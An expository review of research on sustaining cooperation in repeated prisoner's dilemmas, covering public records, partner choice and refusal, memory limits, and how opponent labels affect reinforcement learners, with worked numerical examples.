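A public record gives players information about the partner they are about to meet, which is the only kind of information that works in a population of any size, but its value is limited by what the entries reveal. Heller and Mohlin studied an infinite population of very patient players who meet at random. Before each meeting, a player sees k acts drawn at random from everything the partner has done to others. A small share of players are committed to fixed strategies of their own, not necessarily constant defection.

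On the economists' scale, a player gains g by defecting against a cooperator and l by defecting against a defector. Whether the record can support cooperation depends on whether g or l is larger.

Suppose Alice is going to defect in a certain share of her encounters. Her record will look the same whomever she defects against, so she should defect where it pays most. If g is larger than l, it pays most against partners who are likely to cooperate, and those partners have clean records. When everyone reasons like this, a clean record brings no better treatment than a bad one, and always defecting becomes the best strategy. Heller and Mohlin prove that when g is larger than l, defection is the only outcome that survives the presence of committed players, however many past acts are visible. Their proof assumes that a player responds only to the partner's record. If players may also use their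 own history and the date, the result is weaker, but full cooperation remains impossible.

If l is larger than g, a player gains most from defecting against partners who are likely to defect, so players have a reason to defect only against those with bad records. Cooperation can then last, provided players see at least two of a partner's past acts. They cooperate if the sample contains no defections, defect if it contains two or more, and defect with an average probability q if it contains exactly one.

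The probability q that a player punishes a single defection in a sample must be above 0 but not too high. If players always overlooked a single defection (q = 0), Alice could defect occasionally and almost always go unpunished, because two of her defections would rarely appear in the same small sample. If players always punished one (q = 1), defection would spread through the records. Each act appears in k later samples on average, so one defection would provoke k more, and each of those would go on the punisher's own record. In general, each defection provokes roughly kq more, so kq must stay below 1.

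Heller and Mohlin work through a case with g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, in which the committed players cooperate half the time at random. The equilibrium value of q is 1/6, so a defection that observers see on its own leads on average to about a third of another one, which is too few for defection to keep spreading. If 1% of the players are committed, the figures imply that the other players defect in about 0.5% of their encounters. A third of those defections hit innocent players or players whose only offence was punishing someone.

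In this model, a defection in a player's record is evidence that they are more likely to defect again only because the population includes committed players.

The matrix with 4, 3, 1 and 0 lies on the border, since g = l = 1/2. Cooperation is an equilibrium there, but only defection withstands invasion by small groups of players who change strategy together. If only the sucker's payoff S changes, the record can support cooperation at S = −1, where l rises to 1, but not at S = 0.5, where l falls to 0.25. A lower payoff for cooperating with a defector thus helps cooperation here, because it gives players more reason to care about records.

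What the record contains can matter as much as the payoffs. Heller and Mohlin compared four kinds of entry, with at least two visible in each case:

| Each entry shows | Full cooperation can last if | Payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the partner did | g < l | Borderline |
| Only whether both players cooperated | g < (l + 1)/2 | Yes |
| What both players did | g < (l + 1)/2 | Yes |
| What the partner did, if the other player cooperated | Always | Yes |

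The second kind does not record who was at fault, so a single defection marks both the defector and the victim. If g is above (l + 1)/2, players can deter defection only by punishing a marked partner more than half the time. Because each defection marks two players, it then leads to more than one new defection, and defections increase until nearly everyone defects.

More detail does not always help sustain cooperation. When players see both moves, they can tell that Bob defected against someone who was also defecting. In games above the same limit, that is a worse sign than defecting against a cooperator, because a player who defects against a cooperator is more often a normal player responding to a defection on the partner's record than a committed one. Bob's partners therefore do best by defecting against him, which removes the incentives that cooperation depends on. The fourth kind of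 entry avoids this by leaving out what players do to defectors, so Alice can defect against Charlie without any mark on her record. With these entries, cooperation can last in every prisoner's dilemma.

### When one act reaches the whole group

Private records, blacklists and public records all depend on Bob being able to treat Alice and Charlie differently once he knows who they are. Suppose instead that each of 16 players chooses one action per round, which applies to all 15 others. Alice correctly remembers that Charlie has always defected and that the other 14 have always cooperated. If she keeps cooperating, Charlie goes on exploiting her, but if she defects, she also defects against the 14 cooperators.

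A fixed rule cannot avoid this problem. Suppose everyone but Charlie cooperates as long as at least a certain share of the others did so in the last round. If the required share is 14/15 or less, they all keep cooperating, and Charlie earns 4 points while they earn 2.8 each. If it is higher, they all stop cooperating and everyone earns 1. Partner-specific memory improves neither result.

This is the same game as a public good in which each player who works loses 1 point and gives each of the 15 others 0.2 points, on top of a basic income of 1. If Alice refuses to work, she keeps her point and lowers Charlie's income from 4 to 3.8, but the other 14 players also lose 0.2 each. If the game were played in separate pairs, all 15 could refuse to cooperate only with Charlie.

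In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) turn this difference into a general test. They call an action "population dominant" if anyone who takes it earns more than the population average, by a margin proportional to the share of players who do something else. The other players cannot keep the payoff of someone who takes such an action low without hurting themselves as much. If the committed players take this action, cooperation is impossible in a large population, whatever the players can observe about each other.

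The argument is much the same as for anonymous players. If some rational players cooperate, the committed players earn more on average than the rational players do, and one more committed player makes almost no difference when the number of committed players is sufficiently uncertain. Alice would therefore imitate the committed players, unless nearly everybody is already defecting.

The test separates games that look similar:

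- **Prisoner's dilemma with identifiable partners.** An action here is a whole list, with one entry for each possible partner. Defecting against everyone is not population dominant, because the others can defect against that player and cooperate with each other. If players observe all past actions and are patient enough, they can cooperate in a large population despite committed defectors.
- **Public good with voluntary rewards.** Players can send money to anyone they like, and one cent of each dollar is lost on the way. Neither working nor sending money is population dominant, so cooperation fails.
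- **Public good with fines.** If the group can take money from those who don't work, they can end up below the average, and cooperation is possible again.

Rewards fail, even though players can aim them precisely, because they only move money from one member of the group to another. If Bob pays Alice for working, she may do better than Charlie, but Bob does worse, and the average does not rise. Charlie neither works nor pays, so he stays ahead of the average. A fine, by contrast, lowers Charlie's own income. In the example with 16 players, any fine above 1 point that was sure to be imposed would make Alice prefer to work, because shirking saves her only 1 point.

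Many dilemmas fall between games played in separate pairs and a pure public good. In another example from the 2023 paper, cooperating with a partner also benefits everyone else a little. Charlie's partners can deny him the direct benefit, but he still receives this spillover whenever the others cooperate among themselves. If the spillover is small, a defector can still end up below the average, and identifiable players can cooperate. Defecting against everyone becomes population dominant when the spillover is large, and knowing who defected no longer helps the players.

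## Choosing and leaving partners

Tit-for-tat players keep meeting Charlie and defecting against him, but an agent that can choose its partners can stop playing with him. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Charlie earns 13 points from ten meetings with a tit-for-tat player, 4 in the first and 1 in each of the others. If Bob refuses to play after the first meeting, Charlie gets only 4.

Refusing to play can also lose Bob points. Retaliation would have earned him 1 point in each of the nine later meetings, and a missed game earns nothing. He gains by refusing only if he can use the time to play with someone better, such as Alice, with whom he earns 3 points a game. *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2016) starts from a similar prediction that punishment should be more common where individuals cannot escape bad partners, and that partner choice is useful where they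 can switch to better ones.

### Refusing known defectors

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners*, Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion let players choose and refuse partners according to the payoff they expected from each. Mutual cooperation emerged faster than when all players had to play each other. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues studied a slightly simpler version in evolving populations of 30, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

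Each player keeps one number per partner, the expected payoff π, and updates it after an encounter that pays U:

π ← ωπ + (1 − ω)U

The weight ω determines how much old experience counts. In every round, a player makes an offer to the partner with the highest π. The player refuses offers from anyone whose π is below a tolerance level and must accept all others.

Suppose π starts at 3, ω is 0.7 and the tolerance level is 1.6. Bob always cooperates. Charlie's first defection lowers Bob's estimate of him to 2.1 and his second lowers it to 1.47, so Bob refuses to play him again. Since they no longer play, the estimate cannot rise and the refusal is permanent. Bob keeps a separate estimate of Alice, which Charlie cannot affect.

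A more careful exploiter can stay within the limit. If Dave defects in every third game, Bob's estimate of him never falls below about 1.63, so Bob has to keep accepting his offers. Dave averages 3.7 points per game and Bob 2. Ashlock and colleagues had earlier found predatory players forming long relationships with victims in this way, while other players ostracized repeat defectors.

Most of the populations that Ashlock and colleagues simulated evolved almost full cooperation. But when players were intolerant, or when refusal and isolation carried little penalty, some populations ended with every player alone, neither making nor accepting offers to play. Counting only defections would make defection look perfectly contained in these populations, because nobody plays. A test of containment therefore also has to count missed games when agents can refuse to play.

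### When memory holds only some opponents

Çetin and Bingol (2014), in *Iterated Prisoners Dilemma with limited attention*, asked how many opponents a player has to remember for refusal to work. Each of their 100 players either always cooperated or always defected, and all refused to play with anyone they remembered as a defector. They played with everyone else, including opponents they had forgotten. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0.

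Take a population with ten defectors in which each pair comes up five times on average, so that each player has about 500 possible games. According to Çetin and Bingol's formulas, the average totals are:

| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody remembers anyone | 1,350 | 2,300 |
| Everybody remembers everyone | 1,350 | 459 |

With no memory, the refusal rule never applies, so defectors play all their games and keep their usual advantage in each. With full memory, a defector plays each opponent once and then has nobody left to play. The cooperators' total does not change, because a cooperator scores 0 whether it is exploited or doesn't play.

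Between these extremes, Çetin and Bingol found a threshold of memory above which cooperators earn more than defectors. The threshold was lower when pairs came up more often, and it also depended on whom players forgot once their memory was full. Forgetting cooperators first worked best, and forgetting defectors first worked worst.

Players treat strangers as cooperators, so forgetting a cooperator changes nothing. If the population has ten defectors, a player with room for 11 names always has a cooperator to forget and never loses a defector's name. Room for 11 names then works as well as room for 100. People tend to remember the rarer type of partner best, which would help here while defectors are few.

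But agents may have no incentive to keep the memory that protects the population. In Cetin and Bingol (2018), *The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation*, agents inherited a memory size and a probability of defecting, and those with higher scores had more offspring. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, memory shrank over the generations, and then defection took over.

A cooperator that refuses Charlie lowers his score without raising its own, so the benefit goes to the whole population. A defector that refuses another defector gives up 1 point. Memory also leads to mistaken refusals. Agents refused anyone who had defected in at least half of their recorded games, so an agent that defects a tenth of the time has a one in ten chance of losing a new partner at their first meeting. The partner then gives up 3 points whenever the agent would have cooperated, and because it refuses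 to play, it gets no new evidence to correct the mistake.

Memory grew only when Cetin and Bingol made players lose points for meeting a defector. With payoffs of 5, 4, −6 and −7, memory in one population repeatedly grew as defection spread and shrank once defectors were rare. Eventually too few cooperators with good memories remained, and defectors took over. With other payoffs, cooperation also failed if the temptation to defect was too strong or the losses were extreme.

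### Refusal where one action reaches every neighbour

Refusing to play can let a learner single out a defector even when it has to treat all its partners alike. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) placed 900 learners on a lattice with four neighbours each. Each learner chose one action per round for all its neighbours but decided separately whether to play with each of them, and a game took place only if both agreed. A learner could therefore cooperate with one neighbour and avoid another in the same round, which is impossible in a pure public good.

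The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation, b for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. Nearly 99% of agents cooperated at b = 1.20, but only 29% did at b = 1.26. In a comparison model without selective interaction, where agents copied successful neighbours, 54% cooperated even at b = 1.1. Longer memory also helped sustain cooperation as b rose from 1.20 to 1.22. Cooperation fell from 64% to 19% among learners that saw only the latest round, but largely held among those that saw four.

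Two features of this design favour refusal. Learners gave up nothing by avoiding a defector, because they never gained anything from playing with one. Ren and Zeng also trained them partly on how well each action was doing across the whole population, information beyond an agent's own experience.

### Choosing partners from a public record

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) showed that selfish Q-learners could learn both whom to choose and how to treat them. In each round, every agent picked a partner, and each pair played one game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The agents could see everyone's latest action towards any partner, so they had a public record rather than partner-specific memory.

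Under random matching, the agents learned to defect. With partner selection, they went through several stages:

1. They defected while they were still bad at choosing partners.
2. From about episode 2,500, they learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them.
3. From about episode 5,000, exploitation fell, and more agents then began to play tit-for-tat.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation.

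Partner selection changes the comparison that leads stateless learners to defect. Defecting still earns 1 more point in any one game, but cooperating attracts more games. Even if no partner retaliated, a cooperator earning 3 points per game would earn more in total than a defector earning 4 if the cooperator played more than a third more games. Retaliation lowers what the defector earns per game, so the cooperator needs fewer extra games to come out ahead.

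The record did not show why an agent had defected, so other agents were less likely to choose a tit-for-tat agent in the round after it punished a defector. Unconditional cooperators avoided this penalty and had the highest rewards at one stage, although they relied on the tit-for-tat agents to restrain defectors. More exploration moved the agents through the stages faster but left less cooperation at the end, and with too little exploration they never reached the cooperative stage.

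Under Anastassacos and colleagues' rules, an agent could not refuse a partner that chose it, which limits how far selection could isolate Charlie. If 16 agents each choose one partner at random, Charlie plays in an eighth of the games on average. If nobody chooses him, he still chooses a partner himself and plays in a sixteenth. Selection can therefore halve his share of the games, while requiring mutual consent could reduce it to zero.

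### Learners with only their own experience

Leung, Turrini and colleagues removed the public record in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026). Each of their 30 Q-learners remembered only the last action that each of the others had played against it. It used these records to choose a partner, then responded to that partner's recorded action. The payoffs were again 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the main comparison averaged 20 simulations.

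| Information and learning | Games ending in mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Own experience; only the agent that chose updates its selection policy | Below 20% |
| Own experience; both partners update | Above 40% |
| One random observer per game as well; both partners update | Above 90% |

Updating both partners helped because it let agents learn about a partner's value from games they had not chosen to play. The observer condition kept this change, so the observer's contribution is the rise from a little over 40% to more than 90%.

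Without an observer, the most common outcome was one agent exploiting the other, rather than the mutual defection that random matching would produce. Some agents had learned to cooperate, and others sought them out to exploit them. At one point, an average of 18 different agents chose each unconditional cooperator within an episode. Partner choice helps defectors find cooperators as well as helping cooperators find each other.

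Leung and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of information, letting agents use everyone's latest action with some probability and their own records otherwise. A probability of 0.3 was enough to produce about 85% mutual cooperation, and a probability of 0.8 matched the result of a full public record.

### Why one observer changes the outcome

The observer adds little information. With 30 agents there are 30 games per round, so each agent plays two on average and records two actions from them. It also watches one game on average, which adds two more. A full public record would provide 29.

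Whom the information is about matters more. Agents with only their own experience tended to return to partners they already knew, choosing 1.5 different ones per episode on average. They learned little about anyone else, so they had few known alternatives if a familiar partner began to defect. With an observer, they chose 4.26 different partners. Tit-for-tat agents in particular attracted many more partners, so they could cooperate with each other and with unconditional cooperators.

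An observer also gives a defector more to lose. If Charlie cheats Bob unseen, only Bob's record of him changes, but if Alice is watching, Charlie may lose both of them as future partners. Leung and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the wider choice of partners. Their comparison supports this explanation but can't separate it from the effect of the larger loss defectors face, because adding an observer changes both.

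Watching one game per round updates an agent's record of each other agent about every 15 rounds in a population of 30 and about every 25 rounds in a population of 50. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation was about 85%. Adding a second observer, which would shorten the interval to about 12 rounds, brought mutual cooperation back above 90%.

When Leung and colleagues halved the exploration rate from 0.01 to 0.005, cooperation began to rise at around episode 25,000 instead of 12,500. At a rate of 0.05, cooperation rose sooner but reached a lower level, staying below 80%, because more agents became unconditional cooperators and the population was less able to resist defectors. Lowering or raising the learning rate had effects similar to lowering or raising the exploration rate.

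The observer also brings back a weakness of public records, because an agent stores only the latest action it has experienced or seen, regardless of its target. If Bob sees Alice defect against Charlie in retaliation, he may defect against her at their next meeting. Only one outsider sees each game, which limits the problem, and the high rate of cooperation suggests that it did little harm among these learners.

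None of the populations included a committed defector, so the experiment does not show how well the other agents would have contained one. The share of cooperative games could also be a misleading measure of containment, because it rises if agents simply choose defectors less often.

### Leaving without remembering

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) gave its learners even less information. Twenty agents started in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each game, either partner could leave, and everyone without a partner was randomly matched again. An agent knew nothing about a new partner. It remembered its current partner's last action only until the two separated, so former partners met again as strangers.

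Agents had one policy for the first game with a partner and another for all later games. In the first game, an agent has no information to respond to, so for that decision it is a stateless learner, and it learned to defect within about 100 episodes. Over the next several million episodes, most agents learned to do the following:

1. Defect against a new partner.
2. Stay for another game, even if the partner also defected.
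3. From then on, cooperate unconditionally or play tit-for-tat, and often leave a partner that defects.

When the agents could choose to stay with a partner or leave, mutual cooperation settled at about 75% of games. Without that choice, and matched at random, they quickly learned to defect.

Initially defecting against strangers protects the population from agents that cheat and run. If everyone cooperated with strangers, an agent could exploit a new partner every round and leave before the partner could respond, earning 5 points per round instead of 3. Some agents learned early to leave partners that cooperated. When strangers defect, cheating and running earns only 1 point per round, so an established cooperative partnership becomes valuable.

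Having to start again thus partly substitutes for a lasting record. In a population with permanent memory or a shared blacklist, Charlie could not escape his past by leaving. Here he can, but he then has to begin with another stranger who defects.

Agents that defect in their first game with a new partner must stay together after it if they are to start cooperating. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) includes a fixed rule under which pairs stay together only if both partners cooperate. Under this rule, such agents would separate after every game and never start cooperating.

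### What the initial defection costs

For a pair that stays together, the cost can be small. An episode lasts 20 rounds, so two agents that always cooperate earn 60 points each. If they defect once and then cooperate, they earn 58. But the result depends on whether someone forgives the initial defection. If agents follow their learned rules exactly and stay together after defecting against each other in the first round, they earn:

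| How the two agents play from round 2 | Points over 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate unconditionally | 58 each |
| One cooperates unconditionally, the other plays tit-for-tat | 55 and 60 |
| Both play tit-for-tat | 20 each |

Two tit-for-tat agents would keep copying each other's first defection. In the mixed pair, the unconditional cooperator gets nothing in round 2, and if it leaves partners that defect, the pair breaks up just before the other agent would have started cooperating. Russell and colleagues' agents chose their actions with some randomness, so they could escape such patterns. But a mixture of forgiving and retaliating agents must still produce some failed partnerships.

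Initial defection lowers payoffs much more when agents keep changing partners. By the end of training, about 25% of agents still switched partners in each round. If a quarter of agents are always with someone new, and nearly everyone defects at first, mutual cooperation can't rise much above 75%, which is about where it settled. Agents that earn 1 point in a quarter of rounds and 3 in the rest average 2.5, a sixth less than under full cooperation.

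One round of defection with a new partner is also barely enough to deter cheating at these payoffs. An agent that cheats a cooperative partner earns 5 instead of 3. If the partner leaves, the agent then earns 1 instead of 3 in its first round with a stranger. That loss cancels the gain, even if the stranger cooperates from the second round on. With a temptation payoff of 4, the agent would gain 1 and lose 2, so the same initial defection would clearly deter cheating.

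Russell and colleagues note that, with their payoffs, a two-step sequence gives no cooperative equilibrium if a deviation only restarts the game. In a population, leaving can be worse for an agent than a restart because cooperators tend to stay together, so an agent looking for a new partner is more likely to find a defector. In the run they examined in detail, all the cooperators had paired up by episode 5 million, and the defectors could pair only with each other.

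Charlie's payoff depends heavily on this sorting. If his next partner is an unconditional cooperator that leaves after being cheated, he earns 1 in the first round and 5 in the second. If he could repeat this with one such partner after another, he would average 3 points per round, the same as each of two agents that always cooperate with each other. If only defectors are available, he averages 1. Partners' ability to leave therefore contains his defection only while most cooperators are already in lasting partnerships.

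A longer trial period would deter cheating more strongly, but it would also lower the payoff from every new partnership. When Russell and colleagues gave agents separate policies for the first, second and later games, most learned to defect in both of the first two. Mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. Russell and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the greater variety of strategies and frequent switching, which made it harder for agents to learn which behaviour led to a lasting partnership.

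An agent that could remember former partners would not have to test them again. In a population of 20, it would need at most 19 trial games, one for each possible partner, however often it changed partners. Without that memory, it must play another trial game every time a partnership ends, even if it has already cooperated with its next partner.

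## Learners given the opponent's identity can cooperate less

An agent that recognizes former partners does not have to test them again, but a learner must also work out how to treat each one. If it learns a separate response to every opponent, it gets little practice with each, and the opponents keep changing in the meantime. Son and colleagues found that when learners saw no more of an opponent's history than its last action, they cooperated much less if they also knew who the opponent was.

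### What separate estimates cost

Suppose Bob is one of 32 learners and chooses his action according to what his opponent did last. He has two states, one for opponents who last cooperated and one for those who last defected. He keeps an estimate for each of the two actions in each state, which makes four estimates. If he keeps separate estimates for each of his 31 opponents, he has 62 states and 124 estimates, and each state gets about one thirty-first of the experience a shared state would get.

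Suppose Bob's learning rate is 0.1, and he values cooperating with Charlie at 3 and defecting against him at 1. Bob must lose to Charlie 11 times before he prefers to defect against him. That takes about 340 rounds if Bob plays one game per round against a random opponent. If he used the same estimates for every opponent, his losses to other defectors would also count, and he would prefer to defect sooner.

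The estimates also become outdated. At this learning rate, the last ten uses of an action make up about 65% of its estimate. If Bob cooperates in every round, he updates a shared estimate ten times in ten rounds, but he needs about 310 rounds to update a separate estimate for Alice ten times. By then, Alice may have learned to behave differently.

Sharing estimates lets Bob apply what he has learned to opponents he has never met, but it also makes him treat any two opponents with the same record alike. Suppose Alice always cooperates and Dave retaliates. Bob would earn the most by exploiting Alice and cooperating with Dave, but if both cooperated last time, he can't tell them apart. Sharing therefore lowers Bob's score somewhat and gives Alice some protection.

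This problem arises when Bob has to learn a separate rule for each opponent, and partner-specific memory does not require that. If he looks up what Charlie last did to him and applies one rule to everybody, such as tit-for-tat, he still has only two states, and a single loss is enough for him to start defecting against Charlie. The agents in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) do learn a separate rule for each opponent, with one state per opponent and no record of past actions. But their rewards also take the opponent's payoff into account, so the paper does not test purely selfish agents.

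A neural network's estimates are partly shared across opponents and partly separate. It uses the same weights for all opponents, so experience with one can change how it treats another. It can also learn to ignore the label, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Thirty-two learners with and without labels

Son and colleagues used deep Q-learners, which estimate the value of actions with a neural network instead of a table. In every round, each of the 32 agents chose a partner from all the others, so an agent played two games per round on average. The payoffs were 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. Defecting gained an agent 0.1, which is a quarter of the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is half the difference.

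The agents saw a public record of their opponent's last one, five or ten actions. In three of the six settings, they also saw a five-bit label identifying the opponent. A second network in each agent used the same information to choose partners. Son and colleagues ran each setting for 200,000 rounds with 20 random seeds and measured mutual cooperation over the last 100 rounds.

| Actions in the record | Without label | With label |
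|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperation spread within 50,000 rounds and then held | Below 30% of games; rose to 40% early on, then fell to 20% and kept slowly declining |
| 5 or 10 | Similar final level, but the peak came at about 100,000 rounds | Above 50% of games; rose steadily after the first quarter of the run |

The length of the record made a large difference to the final level of cooperation with the label, but no significant difference without it. At lengths of five and ten, the confidence intervals with and without the label overlapped, so Son and colleagues concluded that the label no longer had a significant effect. But overlapping intervals from 20 runs do not show that the effect was zero.

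A simple shortage of data is unlikely to explain the low cooperation. An agent plays about 400,000 games over 200,000 rounds, or nearly 13,000 with each opponent if the games are evenly spread. But the agents discard their stored games after every round's update to keep their training data current. A network trained this way may partly overwrite what it has learned about one opponent while learning about others.

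### Why a name may help exploiters more

Even without labels, seeing a longer record of an opponent's actions initially helped exploiters. A single cooperative action shows that an opponent is probably not a defector, but not whether it would retaliate. Son and colleagues found that agents that saw longer records could choose unconditional cooperators and avoid retaliators, whose records contained more defections.

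For example, suppose half of all candidates always cooperate and the other half are retaliators, and a fifth of the opponents a retaliator meets have just defected. With the experiment's exploration rate of 0.05, seeing a candidate cooperate once raises the probability that it is an unconditional cooperator from 50% to only 55%. Seeing it cooperate ten times in a row raises the probability to about 90%. Cooperation in the experiment recovered only after most of the exploited agents had learned to retaliate.

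A label also lets an exploiter return to a known victim. Son and colleagues attribute the low cooperation to an imbalance in what defectors and cooperators have to learn. Other agents rarely choose a defector, so it mostly plays the partner it chose and only has to learn to defect against that one. Many agents choose a cooperator, so it may have to learn to resist each of them separately.

This explanation is incomplete, because an exploiter and its victim play the same games and get equal practice with each other. If five agents exploit Alice, she has five responses to learn but also plays five times as many games. With a separate table for each opponent, she could learn all five responses as quickly as each exploiter learns about her. The imbalance could come from having to fit all the responses into one network, or from exploiters who move on when their victim starts to retaliate, so that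 the next victim has to learn to retaliate from scratch.

Alice could also ignore the labels and defect against anyone whose last action was a defection. Agents without labels had only this information and cooperated more, so the labels seem to have made a useful general rule harder to learn. The opponent's identity took up five of the network's seven inputs when the record held one action, but only five of 25 when it held ten. Son and colleagues suggest that longer records made agents rely less on identity. They also found that agents with labels and short records concentrated on fewer partners, and that they did so less when records were longer.

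The experiment leaves several possible causes tangled together:

- **Choosing or playing.** Both the network that chose partners and the one that played the game received the label. In the earlier partner-selection experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, only the selection network had implicit information about identity, and cooperation emerged. This points to the label's effect on play, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.
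- **Identity or extra inputs.** Five random bits would have made the network's task harder without identifying anyone. A run with such bits would show how much of the drop came from the extra inputs alone.
- **Labels or partner choice.** Son and colleagues did not test labels under random matching, where exploiters cannot seek out their victims.
- **Identity or private memory.** The agents had only a public record, so the result is not evidence against partner-specific memory.

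There was also no committed defector, and the cooperation rate combines all games, so we cannot tell whether the labels spread defection between pairs or made each pair more likely to defect on its own.

### Knowing the opponent instead of watching it

A two-player experiment found a similar effect in a different way. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose networks could use the whole history of a 100-round game. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen responses to the previous round. The agents did not know which opponent they faced and had to infer it from its behaviour. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

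When Weis and colleagues told the agents who they were playing, the learners ended in mutual defection. The same happened when they trained only against another learner. Weis and colleagues ran these comparisons with ten random seeds and explained the cooperative result in three steps:

1. Playing many different opponents teaches an agent to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adjust to it.
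2. An opponent can exploit this flexibility through "extortion", which means rewarding the agent's cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share of the gains.
3. When two agents both try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards more cooperation.

When the steps were tested separately, a new learner that trained against an adaptable agent with frozen parameters learned to extort it. Two such extorters then became more cooperative when they trained against each other.

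An agent that knows from the start that it faces another learner has less need to adjust during the game. Its opponent then has less to gain by trying to influence it, and the process that leads to cooperation does not start. In both experiments, agents may have relied on their opponents' identity and paid less attention to what their opponents did.

The parallel is not exact. Weis and colleagues' agents received a full description of the simple programs' strategies, much more than an index number. When the opponent was another learner, they received only a flag, which did not have to distinguish among many individuals. Each game also had only two players, so defection could not spread to a third.

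*Mixed Memory Q-Learner* (Dollbo, 2021), an undergraduate thesis, describes a learner that recognized opponents from earlier games and resumed learning where it had left off. It could also change how many past actions it used. It did better against certain opponents but did not learn to cooperate with cooperative ones. Recognizing an opponent helps a selfish learner find the actions that score well against that opponent, and these need not be cooperative.

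### More neighbours, more defection

Son and colleagues also tested learners on networks without giving them labels or a choice of partner. Each agent played randomly assigned neighbours and saw only the opponent's last action. They generated 100 networks of each of three types, all with 32 agents, and ran each network for 100,000 rounds.

| Type of network | What varied | Mutual defection at the end |
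|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi: every pair has the same chance of a link | Chance of a link, from 0.1 to 1 | Complete in most runs with a chance above 0.2 |
| Barabási–Albert: new agents tend to link to well-connected ones | Links per new agent, from 1 to 4 | Higher with more links |
| Watts–Strogatz: four links per agent on average, some of them moved at random | Share of links moved, from 0 to 1 | Higher with more moved links, but less consistently |

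Defection was also more common when the average path, the average number of links separating two agents, was shorter. In the Erdős–Rényi networks, all but one run with an average path below 2.5 ended with more than 80% mutual defection. In the Barabási–Albert networks, mutual defection never exceeded 60% when the average path was longer than 3. In the Watts–Strogatz networks, mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average path was longer than 3.5, but could exceed 90% when the path was shorter than 3.

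To explain the effect of having more neighbours, Son and colleagues started from three ways of playing against tit-for-tat:

| Response to tit-for-tat | Total discounted payoff | At δ = 0.99 | At δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | R/(1 − δ) | 20 | 0.25 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Always defect | T + δP/(1 − δ) | −19.5 | 0.25 |

All three give the same reward at δ = 0.2 because, with these payoffs, cooperating always lowers an agent's reward by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 0.5. The threshold is the ratio of these two amounts, c/b, as in the general condition for a fixed pair. Below it, always defecting gives the highest reward.

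Son and colleagues then argue that an agent with more neighbours is more likely to face a different strategy from one game to the next, and that this acts much like a lower discount factor. This is plausible, but the effect is too small to fit the results. If only the cheated partner retaliated, the weight on the next meeting with that partner at δ = 0.99 would be about 0.94 with six neighbours and 0.76 with 31. It would take nearly 400 neighbours to reduce it to 0.2. Yet most Erdős–Rényi runs ended in complete defection once agents had more than about six neighbours on average.

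The record in this experiment was also public, so changing partners did not let an agent escape retaliation. Defecting raises Alice's payoff by 0.1 now and lowers it by 0.5 in the next game if her next opponent retaliates. If the others' strategies are fixed and a share ρ of her neighbours are retaliators, she does better by cooperating when δρ > 0.2. At δ = 0.99, just over a fifth of her neighbours must be retaliators, however many she has.

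The number of neighbours can still matter, because small neighbourhoods differ more from each other. Suppose five of the 32 agents retaliate. If everyone is linked to everyone, each of the others meets a retaliator in 16% of games and does better by defecting. If each agent has four random neighbours, about 52% of the others have at least one retaliator among them. Retaliators then make up at least a quarter of these agents' neighbours, so these agents do better by cooperating. Sparse networks can therefore sustain some cooperation without any change in effective discounting.

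Even this calculation assumes that Alice connects the later loss with her earlier defection. Son and colleagues' learners saw their opponent's record but not their own. Alice's next opponent had chosen its last action before it could react to her defection, so her next state didn't show that retaliation was coming. The retaliation then lowered her estimate for whatever action she took in that later game. As with stateless learners in fixed pairs, cooperation may have depended partly on neighbours' estimates rising and falling together, which is easier when the same few agents keep meeting.

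The discounting argument cannot explain the Watts–Strogatz results, because moving links does not change the average number of neighbours. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster when paths are shorter, but the average path among 32 agents is only about 4.4 links even when no links are moved. The runs lasted 100,000 rounds, so a difference in speed alone should have disappeared by the end. Moving links also breaks up groups whose members are all neighbours of each other, which could make local cooperation harder to sustain. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of path length.

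Confusion between partners made small neighbourhoods safer in Reiter and colleagues' crosstalk model, but it did not affect these learners because they had no private records.

### How a benchmark can test recognition

A learner can memorize how to treat an opponent that keeps the same label throughout training. A benchmark can prevent this by changing the labels between episodes. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) did this in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, using a prisoner's dilemma for eight players. Each player's colour stayed the same for an episode of 1,000 steps and changed at random before the next. Knowing that the blue player had defected in the previous episode was therefore useless, so an agent had to observe and remember each player's behaviour during the current one.

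The players moved around a map collecting "cooperate" and "defect" resources. When one fired a beam at another, they played a game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each player's action depended on the resources it held, so a player with three "cooperate" resources and one "defect" resource counted as three-quarters cooperative. Players could watch what others collected and decide whether to approach them.

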